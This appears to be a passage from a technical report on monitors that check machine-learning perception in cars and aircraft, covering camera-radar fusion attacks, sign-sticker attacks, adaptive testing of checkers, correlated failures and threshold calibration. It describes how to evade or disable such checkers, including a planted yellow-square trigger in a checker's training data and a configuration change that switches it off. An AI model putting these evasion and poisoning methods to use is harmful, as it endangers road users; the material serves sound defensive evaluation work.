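How the system uses the second sensor also matters. In many cars, one network fuses the sensors' readings into a single result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion networks with eight disturbances of the camera image and three of the radar data. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe errors even when the radar data was intact, because the networks relied mostly on the camera. The radar disturbances did less harm. *Agent-OBJ*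 (2026) also notes that fusion makes it harder to deceive all the sensors with one attack, but that disturbing a single sensor can still spoil the fused result.

A separate checker can compare the sensors before fusion and flag a disagreement. An attacker can get past it only by making the sensors agree on something false, which is possible. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which 3D-printed objects fooled a camera and a laser scanner at the same time and evaded every fusion-based detector tested. An attacker may not need to alter what the sensors measure. In another study the survey describes, delaying the laser data by one frame reduced the accuracy of 3D object detection by 88.5%.

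There is little evidence on such attacks. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted only one sensor, with little testing in the real world. Their own attack on two sensors at once created convincing phantom objects, but only in simulation. Until there is more evidence, a developer can reasonably claim that a second sensor makes an attack harder, but not how much harder. The second sensor helps less if the main model and checker share a sensor, or if an attack made for one also works on the other.

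### Several frames and real roads

A printed patch has to keep working as the car moves and the distance, angle and light change. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone and found that the attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, which is how a driver usually approaches a sign. PAD, one of the best defences on digital images, did worse than many others on the photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches.

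Whether repeated frames help the attacker depends on the goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, discovered that commercial sign readers commonly remember a sign from the moment they recognise it until the car has passed. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed every time the system could recognise it. To create a false sign, one success is enough. If there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability p, the chances are

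$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

Over 20 moments, an attack that has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds overall only 12% of the time, while one that has a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds overall 88% of the time. The moments are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but it can still be large. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model's weights.

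A checker can use memory in the same way. If the system keeps any flag on a sign until the car has passed it, the attacker has to get past the checker in every frame. This would also make false alarms last longer, which an attacker who only wants to stop the car could exploit.

Wang and colleagues also tested hiding attacks on four commercial car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. But some attacks worked every time on a particular car's sign reader. The stickers had been designed using publicly available models, so the tests don't show what an attacker with a copy of the car's own software could do.

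An attack can also cause errors in the perception model without changing what the car does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier result in which attacks that hid objects more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues tested printed patterns on three complete driving programs in a simulator. Some patterns made the neural network give wrong steering commands, but the steering controller or a rule based on GPS overrode them. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on more of the programs. The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the controllers or rules, so an attacker who also knew those might do more damage.

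Other simulations show much worse results. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two advanced driving programs that use both cameras and a laser scanner. They simulated blur caused by sound waves, electromagnetic interference with the camera, and ghost objects added digitally to the image. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. They propose a checker that looks for inconsistencies across the image and over time. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacking vehicle that continuously influences another car's cameras to lead it along a different route. Tests that give a checker one frame at a time might never include this kind of attack.

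### What a credible adaptive evaluation includes

The evaluation has to start by specifying an attacker, as the stop-sign requirement does. At least one test should give the attacker the weights of both the main model and the checker, because a manufacturer can't count on keeping them secret for the life of a car. Tests with attackers who know less are useful only as additional results.

The attack has to target the main model, the checker and any image processing between them together. The attack succeeds if the main model is wrong, the checker accepts the input, and the error lasts long enough to affect the vehicle. Testers should fix the checker's threshold beforehand and report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also recommend testing on more than one set of images and publishing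 the code.

Testers have to design attacks around the particular checker, because running a standard attack from a software library is not enough. When an attack fails, they have to find out why. Some faults in an attack are easy to spot. An attacker with more knowledge or more freedom can do everything a weaker one can, so if the stronger attacker succeeds less often, the search for a successful input is faulty. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit should always succeed, since they can replace the whole image. If the attack fails even then, its failures under tighter limits are not evidence that the checker is robust.

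For small changes spread over the whole image, testers can also compare the checker's result with that of the best robust classifier against changes half as large. If the checker appears to do much better, they should keep attacking it before believing the result. For patches, they can report the certified share as a guaranteed minimum and the result of the strongest attack found as a maximum.

Physical tests should follow the digital ones, with printed objects, realistic distances and lighting, and the complete vehicle reacting to what it perceives. They should not replace the digital tests, since an attack may fail on the road only because its designer knew too little about the car. It also helps if the attackers did not build the checker. Their report should include the failed attacks and the time spent on each, so that readers can tell whether the checker withstood months of expert work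 or nobody seriously tried to break it.

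## What must be true of the checker for it to be trusted

A detection rate from a test set describes one checker paired with one main model under one set of conditions. It carries over to the road or the runway only if four assumptions hold. First, the checker errs on different inputs from the main model. Second, the checker receives the information it needs, and its flags reach the fallback. Third, nobody has tampered with the checker's data, weights or supply chain. Fourth, the main model is still the one that engineers used when they assessed the checker.

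Functional safety standards for safety-related electronics have long required something similar. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains that, under these standards, engineers who put a monitor around a learned component must look for common-cause failures, where one fault disables both parts, and cascading failures, where a fault in one part spreads to the other. For example, the main model might use so much memory on a shared chip that the checker runs late. If the two parts are independent enough, engineers may treat the main model as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet the main model's whole safety requirement. This is awkward if the monitor is learned too, since Morikawa and Matsubara concluded that a learned component couldn't meet the standards' requirements directly.

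### Information in, flags out

Many networks shrink images to save computation. If a checker reduces an image from 1,920 pixels wide to 224, a pedestrian 60 pixels tall shrinks to 7, which may be too few for the checker to tell whether the main model has missed someone. If the checker and the main model share a camera, mud on the lens can hide the same pedestrian from both.

A fault in the software between the sensor and the networks can also make both the perception network and the checker fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from readings of the angle at which air meets the wing caused the accident, and the aircraft had no differently designed backup for it. In a car, the equivalent is the program that sets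 the exposure and removes noise before either network receives the image.

A correct flag is no use if the system ignores it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled pumping between tanks gave the right commands, but a fault in it kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate, simpler device monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because the pumping computers had better sensor data. A system that ignores its checker whenever the main model is very confident would repeat this mistake.

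### Data, weights and supply chain

An attacker who can't get near a vehicle may still be able to reach the data used to train its checker. Suppose the checker predicts the main model's errors, and the attacker adds a few hundred photographs to its training set. Each contains a small yellow square and is labeled "safe", although the main model misses a pedestrian in some of them. The checker may learn to accept any image with a yellow square. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal this, because their images don't contain the square.

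Checkers that learn only from familiar images are also vulnerable. In a box checker, one strange training image can stretch a neuron's interval from 0–5 to 0–50. The checker then accepts any value from 0 to 50 for that neuron.

Attackers may not need to tamper with training. Lowering the cosine threshold of Zimmermann and colleagues' error predictor to −1 in a configuration file would effectively switch the checker off. That checker also uses DINO, a network that someone else trained. If the main model and the checker build on the same downloaded network, one altered file can corrupt both.

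A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. It would expose the altered threshold, but not the yellow squares, which were there before training began. Developers need records of where each image and label came from to guard against the squares. They can also have the vehicle regularly test the checker on a few stored images that it should flag. This would catch a disabled checker, but probably not one with a hidden trigger.

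### The joint failure rate

The assumption that the two models err on different inputs is the hardest to satisfy. Let p(x) be the probability that the main model errs on an input of kind x, such as a wet street at dusk, and q(x) the probability that the checker would accept such an error. If X is the kind of input that comes next in operation, the probability of an undetected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[p(X)\,q(X)] = \mathbb{E}[p(X)]\;\mathbb{E}[q(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(p(X),\,q(X)\big).$$

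The left side multiplies the two probabilities for each kind of input and averages over all kinds. The right side follows from the definition of covariance, which is positive if the checker tends to do badly on the same kinds of input as the main model. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) developed this formula for pairs of conventional programs. There, p(x) is the chance that a program written using one method fails on input x, and q(x) is the same chance for another method. The paper generalises a result by Eckhardt and Lee, who assumed that both teams use the same method. Under that assumption, p and q are identical and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. Unless all inputs are equally hard, two such programs will therefore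 fail together more often than the product suggests, even if the teams never communicate.

The intuition in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) is that one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. With different methods, the covariance could even be negative if each method does well on the inputs that are hard for the other. But they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

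Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and 1% are hard, with these rates:

| Inputs | Share | Main model errs | Checker would miss the error | Undetected errors per million inputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| All | 100% | 0.00199 | 0.0149 | 510 |

An engineer who multiplied the two averages would expect 0.00199 × 0.0149, or about 30 undetected errors per million inputs. The true figure is 510, which is 17 times as high. Nearly all of these errors come from the 1% of inputs that are hard for both models. The checker's average miss rate over all inputs is only 1.5%, but it misses about 26% of the errors that the main model makes.

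Now suppose the developers improve the main model, cutting its error rate on easy inputs from 0.001 to 0.0001. Its total errors fall from 1,990 per million inputs to 1,099, but undetected errors fall only from 510 to 501, because the checker was already catching nearly all the errors that the improvement removed. The share of errors that the checker misses therefore rises from 26% to 46%. An engineer who still assumed 26% would predict only 282 undetected errors per million inputs.

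Halving the main model's error rate on the hard inputs would have been much more useful. It would have removed only 500 errors per million instead of 891, but it would have cut undetected errors from 510 to 260.

### A better driver with a worse monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, turning sensor data directly into driving commands. A separate monitor used lidar (a laser scanner) to track objects ahead and braked if the car came too close for its speed. The monitor had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout.

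The researchers saved the driving network at five stages of training, C1 to C5. They tested each on 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first ran every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. Then they replayed the same sequence of actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause one. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

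C2 and C5 were the safest drivers without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor (C2 → C5) | Coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km, with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

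At every level of traffic, the extra training made the driver crash less often without the monitor but more often with it. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Combining C5's crash rate without the monitor with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

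This is worse than the invented example, where undetected errors fell slightly. If the monitor is unchanged and a driver improves in every kind of situation while meeting each as often as before, the total number of undetected errors can't rise. C5 must therefore have handled some situations worse than C2, or driven into difficult ones more often. Both can happen because training usually rewards better average performance.

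These cars crashed every few kilometres at best, and the results come from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present them to show that the effect can occur, not to estimate how often it does. Unlike the checkers discussed here, the monitor was not learned and read nothing from the driving network. Retraining poses a further problem for a checker that reads hidden layers, because it can change what each neuron responds to. Activation ranges or feature distances recorded from the old network may then be meaningless for the new one. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the whole combination after every change to the learned part.

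### How often separate designs fail together

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently used programs written by people rather than neural networks. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two universities to each write, without discussing it, the same program for deciding from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

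Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, while their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Having the programs written at two universities didn't help either, since the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both.

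The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment using the same specification and 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages, and found the same pattern. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

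In both experiments, combining programs still improved reliability on average. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average benefit is a good reason to add a checker, but it doesn't show how well a particular checker works.

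Neural networks have even more in common than programmers do, because so many learn from the same public data. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that similar architectures tend to make similar errors, including on images. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models on questions about images and measured how strongly each pair correlated in which questions they got right or wrong. The correlation averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

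A correlation of 0.53 is high for a safety argument. If two networks each err on a share e of inputs and their errors have a correlation of r, both err on a share

$$e^2 + r\,e(1-e).$$

If e = 1%, two networks from different families (r = 0.53) would both err on about 0.53% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Two from the same family (r = 0.67) would both err on about 0.67%, so choosing the second network from another family would remove only about a fifth of the joint errors. The correlation could be quite different in a system that errs so rarely, because the study used questions that the models often got wrong.

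Running the same network twice helps even less. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked vision-language models to list the colours along a winding path. Three runs of the same model mostly succeeded and failed on the same images. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. A checker that flags disagreement between runs would have missed those errors.

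Better models may also share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, and that sharing a developer or architecture is also associated with more agreement. The study covered mainly text, but its result fits the invented example, where better training removes easy errors first and leaves those that are hard for every model. All these comparisons involve models doing the same task. A checker with a different task could share fewer errors with the main model, so developers have to measure the overlap for their own pair.

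### Attacks that work on both

Shared weaknesses are especially useful to an attacker. An image altered to cause an error in one network often causes an error in another, which researchers call transfer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that attacks transferred between image classifiers with different designs, and even between classifiers with no training images in common. Physical attacks can transfer too, as a few stickers did in the road tests by Wang and colleagues.

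If the checker is a second sign reader that looks for disagreement, an attack designed for the main model alone may make both give the same wrong answer. If the checker produces a suspicion score, an attacker without its weights can train an imitation of it and search for an image that the main model misreads and the imitation accepts. Using a different kind of network for the checker makes these attacks less likely to transfer to it, but doesn't stop an attacker who has both sets of weights. Tramèr's theorem applies to the pair however different the two networks are.

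Attacks on a sensor, such as those Sahu and colleagues simulated in 2026, affect every network that reads it. A checker that uses the same camera as the perception network receives the same damaged image, even if a different team built it with different data and a different architecture. The checker might still flag heavy blur, since blur is easy to recognise. A realistic ghost object is more dangerous, because both networks may process the image correctly and report something that isn't there.

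A checker that uses lidar or radar would not pick up the ghost unless the attacker also deceived that sensor, which Khan and colleagues have done only in simulation.

### What each kind of separation removes

Morikawa and Matsubara recommend giving redundant learned components different inputs, or different models, training data and development teams. These measures address different causes of joint failure:

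| Separate | What it can remove | What the two models still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps, wrong labels and planted images in one collection | Scenes that are rare in every collection |
| Teams | One team's programming mistakes and private misunderstandings | The specification, public datasets and common misconceptions |
| Architectures | Weaknesses of one network design; some transfer of attacks | Gaps in the training data; damaged sensor images |
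| Sensors | Glare, dirt, faults and attacks that affect one sensor | Weather that affects both; a wrong definition of what counts as an obstacle |

Using separate data for the checker and the perception system probably matters more than using separate teams, because two teams that start from the same images and pre-trained network produce work that is barely independent. Collecting separate data is expensive because someone has to drive, photograph and label everything again. Even then, both datasets may contain almost no examples of rare hazards such as overturned lorries.

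Separating teams also has a drawback. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against writing different versions of the software for its 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different versions on the A320, although the aircraft's certification didn't depend on them.

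Giving the checker a different sensor removes the most dependence between it and the perception system, because it changes the information and not only how a network processes it. It still doesn't guarantee independence. For example, neither a camera nor a laser scanner on the car can detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. Littlewood and colleagues explain that different physical sensors make simultaneous hardware failures less likely, but that the people who design the processing may find the same situations hard.

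A developer choosing a separate checker may have to accept a higher average miss rate to let fewer errors through. In the earlier example with the original main model, the checker could be replaced with one that would miss 5% of errors on easy inputs and 10% on hard ones. The new checker's average miss rate over all inputs is 5.05%, more than three times the old checker's 1.49%. But it lets through only about 150 undetected errors per million inputs instead of 510, because it does better on the hard inputs, where the main model does badly.

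A checker that fails differently from the main model can still miss too many errors. One that missed 60% of errors on every kind of input would have zero covariance with the main model, yet let through 1,194 errors per million. Littlewood and colleagues similarly note that pairing two very different but less reliable programming methods may or may not work better than pairing two good, similar ones. Determining which pair is better requires detailed figures on how each method performs on each kind of input, which developers seldom have.

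### How much to trust learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two approaches to safety. Their own, the dependability perspective, requires engineers to understand almost completely how the critical parts of a system work and fail. They think nobody can understand a large neural network this well, because it learns its behaviour from examples and has far too many possible inputs to test. They therefore argue that engineers should trust learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that they do understand. Under the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the learned parts themselves through better training, analysis, testing and restrictions on their use.

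*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a car with three layers. The first is a learned primary system that drives the car. The last is an automatic emergency brake that uses a simple sensor, such as radar, and rules derived from the physics of braking. Engineers can assure the brake strongly for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. The middle layer is a learned safety system that builds its own, simpler picture of the road.

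If something is lying in the lane, the primary system might classify it as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake would treat it as an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. The learned safety system could recognise a possible hazard earlier and have the car change lanes. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the learned system to fail only "somewhat independently" of the primary system, so they don't rely on it to make the car safe and claim only that it reduces how often the emergency brake has to act.

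This is a sensible role for a learned checker, but the results of Terrosi and colleagues show that a middle layer handling the easy hazards could reduce the emergency brake's coverage by leaving the brake with the hard ones. Engineers would have to measure the brake's coverage with the middle layer in place. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise advise developing all the layers together.

The first argument for assuring learned parts directly is that simple guards are limited. A radar brake reacts to objects ahead but can't detect when the main model has misread a speed limit. It can also brake needlessly or cause a rear-end collision. A more sophisticated guard could simulate each planned manoeuvre and reject dangerous ones, but it would need data about surrounding road users, which comes from a learned perception system. If that system misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path through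 the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and write that such systems need both guards and direct assurance of their learned parts. They also suggest that a guard for perception may have to use AI itself.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls for AI-based checkers that are different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. That is reasonable if the whole safety claim depends on the checker, but it is stricter than necessary for a layer that only has to reduce errors. The replacement checker in the example misses 5% of errors on easy inputs and 10% on hard ones, while the main model is wrong on only 0.2% of inputs. The checker still catches 92% of the main model's errors.

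The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a test can prove. If engineers can measure the joint failure rate on inputs that represent real use, they can rely on a learned checker to that extent without understanding every weight. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is strongest for very rare failures and for conditions that nobody thought to test, because the joint failure rate is hardest to measure there. In those cases, a simple guard with a narrow purpose offers assurance that a second network can't.

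### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby worked out what a sufficiently simple guard can contribute. Their example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one in a thousand demands (occasions when it should shut down the reactor). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

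Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \;\le\; p_A \times p_B .$$

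There is no covariance term because B's imperfection is a property of its whole design, not of a particular demand. A's failure on a demand may suggest that the demand is hard, but a perfect B handles hard demands too. With two ordinary channels that each fail on some demands, a covariance term is needed.

An assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities can still depend on each other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor may start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both, which gives a total of approximately C + p_A p_B. They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B plausible and conservative, which makes the total 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel can't bring the total below C.

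A learned checker can seldom serve as channel B. Perfection here means that no critical failure ever happens, however long the system operates. A single miss in testing disproves that, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require developers to replace the whole channel. Nearly every learned checker with published test results has missed some errors. For these checkers, p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, the failure rate without a checker. Such a checker may still prevent most accidents, but engineers can establish this only by measuring how often it and the main model fail together.

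A clean test record wouldn't be enough either. To support a claim of perfection, Littlewood and Rushby look for a formal specification and a proof that the software meets it, but nobody can specify in terms of pixels what it means to miss a pedestrian. A developer can prove that a brightness check flags every image outside its limits, but the check still isn't perfect, because the main model can also err on a well-lit image. Likewise, even if the geometric check on runway corners does its arithmetic flawlessly, it accepts corners whose errors happen to fit another position.

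The simple channel also needs a limit on false alarms. A device that always stops the car is perfect in the sense that it never fails to stop when it should. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assess needless activations separately, with their own rates and consequences, and add them to the risk. A radar brake limited to large obstacles straight ahead comes much closer to meeting both conditions than a network that has to recognise people.

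In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". The extension may help with simple software that almost certainly works but that nobody can prove flawless. It doesn't help with a checker that misses a few per cent of the main model's errors.

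## Set the threshold and decide what happens to flagged inputs

A checker's suspicion score has no effect until engineers choose the score at which it flags an input and connect the flag to a fallback. These two decisions depend on each other. A car can tolerate many flags if each one only makes it keep a little more distance, but very few if each one triggers an emergency stop.

### A threshold from calibration images

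A common method starts from the false-alarm rate that the system can tolerate. Engineers set aside some ordinary images as a calibration set and keep them out of training, because a checker tends to give its own training images scores that are too low. They run the checker on these n images and store the scores s₁ to sₙ. When a new image arrives with score s, the checker computes its conformal p-value,

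$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

where # counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as s. The extra one on each line stands for the new image itself. The checker flags the image if p is no higher than a chosen limit.

With 999 calibration images and a limit of 1%, the checker flags a new image when (1 + k)/1000 ≤ 0.01, where k is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. So k can be at most 9, which means the checker flags any image that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks. The probability that it ranks in the top ten and is flagged is therefore 10/1000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this figure. The argument works for any score, however the values are distributed.

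The extra 1s matter when the calibration set is small. With 50 images, p can't go below 1/51, or about 2%, so the checker never flags anything at a 1% limit. Without the extra 1s, p would be zero for any image that scored above all 50, and the checker would flag about 2% of ordinary images under a nominal limit of 1%. A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration images. Limiting false alarms to one an hour at 10 frames a second, or one in 36,000 frames, needs at least 35,999.

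The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. For nine out of ten sets of 999 images, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Engineers who need more certainty can collect more images or set a stricter limit.

If the calibration set contains only images the main model got right, the limit applies to the false-alarm rate. If the set also contains images the model got wrong, the limit applies to all flags, including justified ones.

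This calculation does not limit misses. A checker that ignored the image and drew its score at random would meet the 1% limit on false alarms exactly and miss 99% of the main model's errors. Engineers who have a collection of labelled errors can apply the same method to those errors to limit misses instead. With 99 errors and a 5% limit on misses, they would flag every input that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest-scoring error. This limits misses only for errors like those in the collection, and it does not limit false alarms.

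The bound on false alarms also fails when inputs in operation no longer resemble the calibration data. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, for example, a check on image properties sets a lower and an upper limit for each of four properties. The paper's example cut-off puts 1% of the training values beyond each limit. If all eight limits are set this way, the check should flag at most about 8% of images like the training ones. It flagged 19% of the test images, which showed other runways and included some taken from outside the approach cone.

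Counting images can exaggerate how much calibration data there is. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they divided their data, because such images are too similar to treat as separate examples. Their validation set had 1,458 images of only five runways. A threshold calibrated on those images might look precise but be wrong for a new runway.

### Evidence from several frames

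A single odd frame is weak evidence, so some checkers combine the p-values of several frames. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, used a martingale test, which works like a series of bets that the frames are not ordinary. The stake starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by

$$\varepsilon\, p^{\varepsilon - 1},$$

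where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01, exactly 1 for 0.25 and 0.5 for 1. On ordinary frames, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the multiplier averages 1. If the frames are also independent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it reaches some value c is at most 1/c. Ten frames with a p-value of 0.01 raise it to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, which would be overwhelming evidence. To avoid choosing ε, the test averages over all its values:

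$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_i \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon .$$

Cai and Koutsoukos built two checkers on this formula. One takes the p-values of the last 10 to 20 frames and flags when the logarithm of M exceeds a threshold. The other uses an autoencoder to rebuild each frame several times with small random variations, computes M from those copies, and then accumulates the result over time with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test:

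$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_t - \delta), \qquad \text{flag if } S_t > \tau .$$

Subtracting the constant δ on each frame lowers the total S during ordinary driving, and taking the maximum with zero stops S from going negative over a long ordinary stretch, which could hide a later change. One of their settings has δ = 6 and a threshold of τ = 156. If a strange scene gave log M a value of 20 on every frame, S would rise by 14 a frame and cross the threshold on the twelfth.

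The researchers tested both checkers on a simulated emergency brake. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimated the distance from the camera image. The network had learned only from scenes with little or no rain. In one run with heavier rain, its estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the cars collided. When tuned for few false alarms, the checkers flagged all 92 runs with heavy rain and at most two of the 108 ordinary ones.

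The average delay in the results tables was 12 to 24 frames, depending on the version and settings, although the paper's text gives it as below 20. At 20 frames a second, that is 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 17 to 33 metres. Some of this delay is harmless, because it is counted from the moment the rain exceeded the training range, when the distance error was still small. But if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, there are only about 1.2 seconds before the car must start braking, and the slowest version would use all of them. The autoencoder version with 20 copies also took about 65 milliseconds to process each frame, while a new frame arrived every 50, so it would fall further behind the longer the car drove.

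The low number of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The ordinary runs lasted about seven seconds each, 13 minutes of driving in total, and the researchers seem to have tuned the thresholds on the same runs.

The bound of 1/c doesn't apply here either, because neighbouring frames are not independent. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder couldn't rebuild a speed limit sign well, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. In the extreme case, ten frames are identical. An ordinary scene then has a 1% chance of giving a p-value of 0.01 or less, and if it does, all ten frames give the same value. The stake therefore reaches ten million with a probability of one in a hundred, when the bound would allow at most one in ten million.

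In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test, the average correlation between frames' scores fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so they chose windows of ten frames or more. They concede that the p-values within a window are still not guaranteed to be independent. Ten successive frames may contain little more evidence than one or two independent frames. Using only every tenth frame would bring the test closer to meeting its assumptions, but collecting ten p-values would then take four and a half seconds.

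Another option is to calibrate on whole drives. Engineers record the highest value that the test statistic reaches on each of 999 ordinary drives and apply the conformal rule to these maxima. Correlation within a drive is then not a problem, because each drive counts as one example. The resulting threshold limits the share of drives with a false alarm, which is probably more useful to an operator than a limit on the rate per frame. This limit still depends on future drives being like the recorded ones.

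### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured how much their three checks, on position, image properties and internal features, improve a runway detector. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not used in training. A result counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area covered by the two boxes. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

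The last column of the table is a calculation from their figures.

| Checks | Errors caught, share of all images | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

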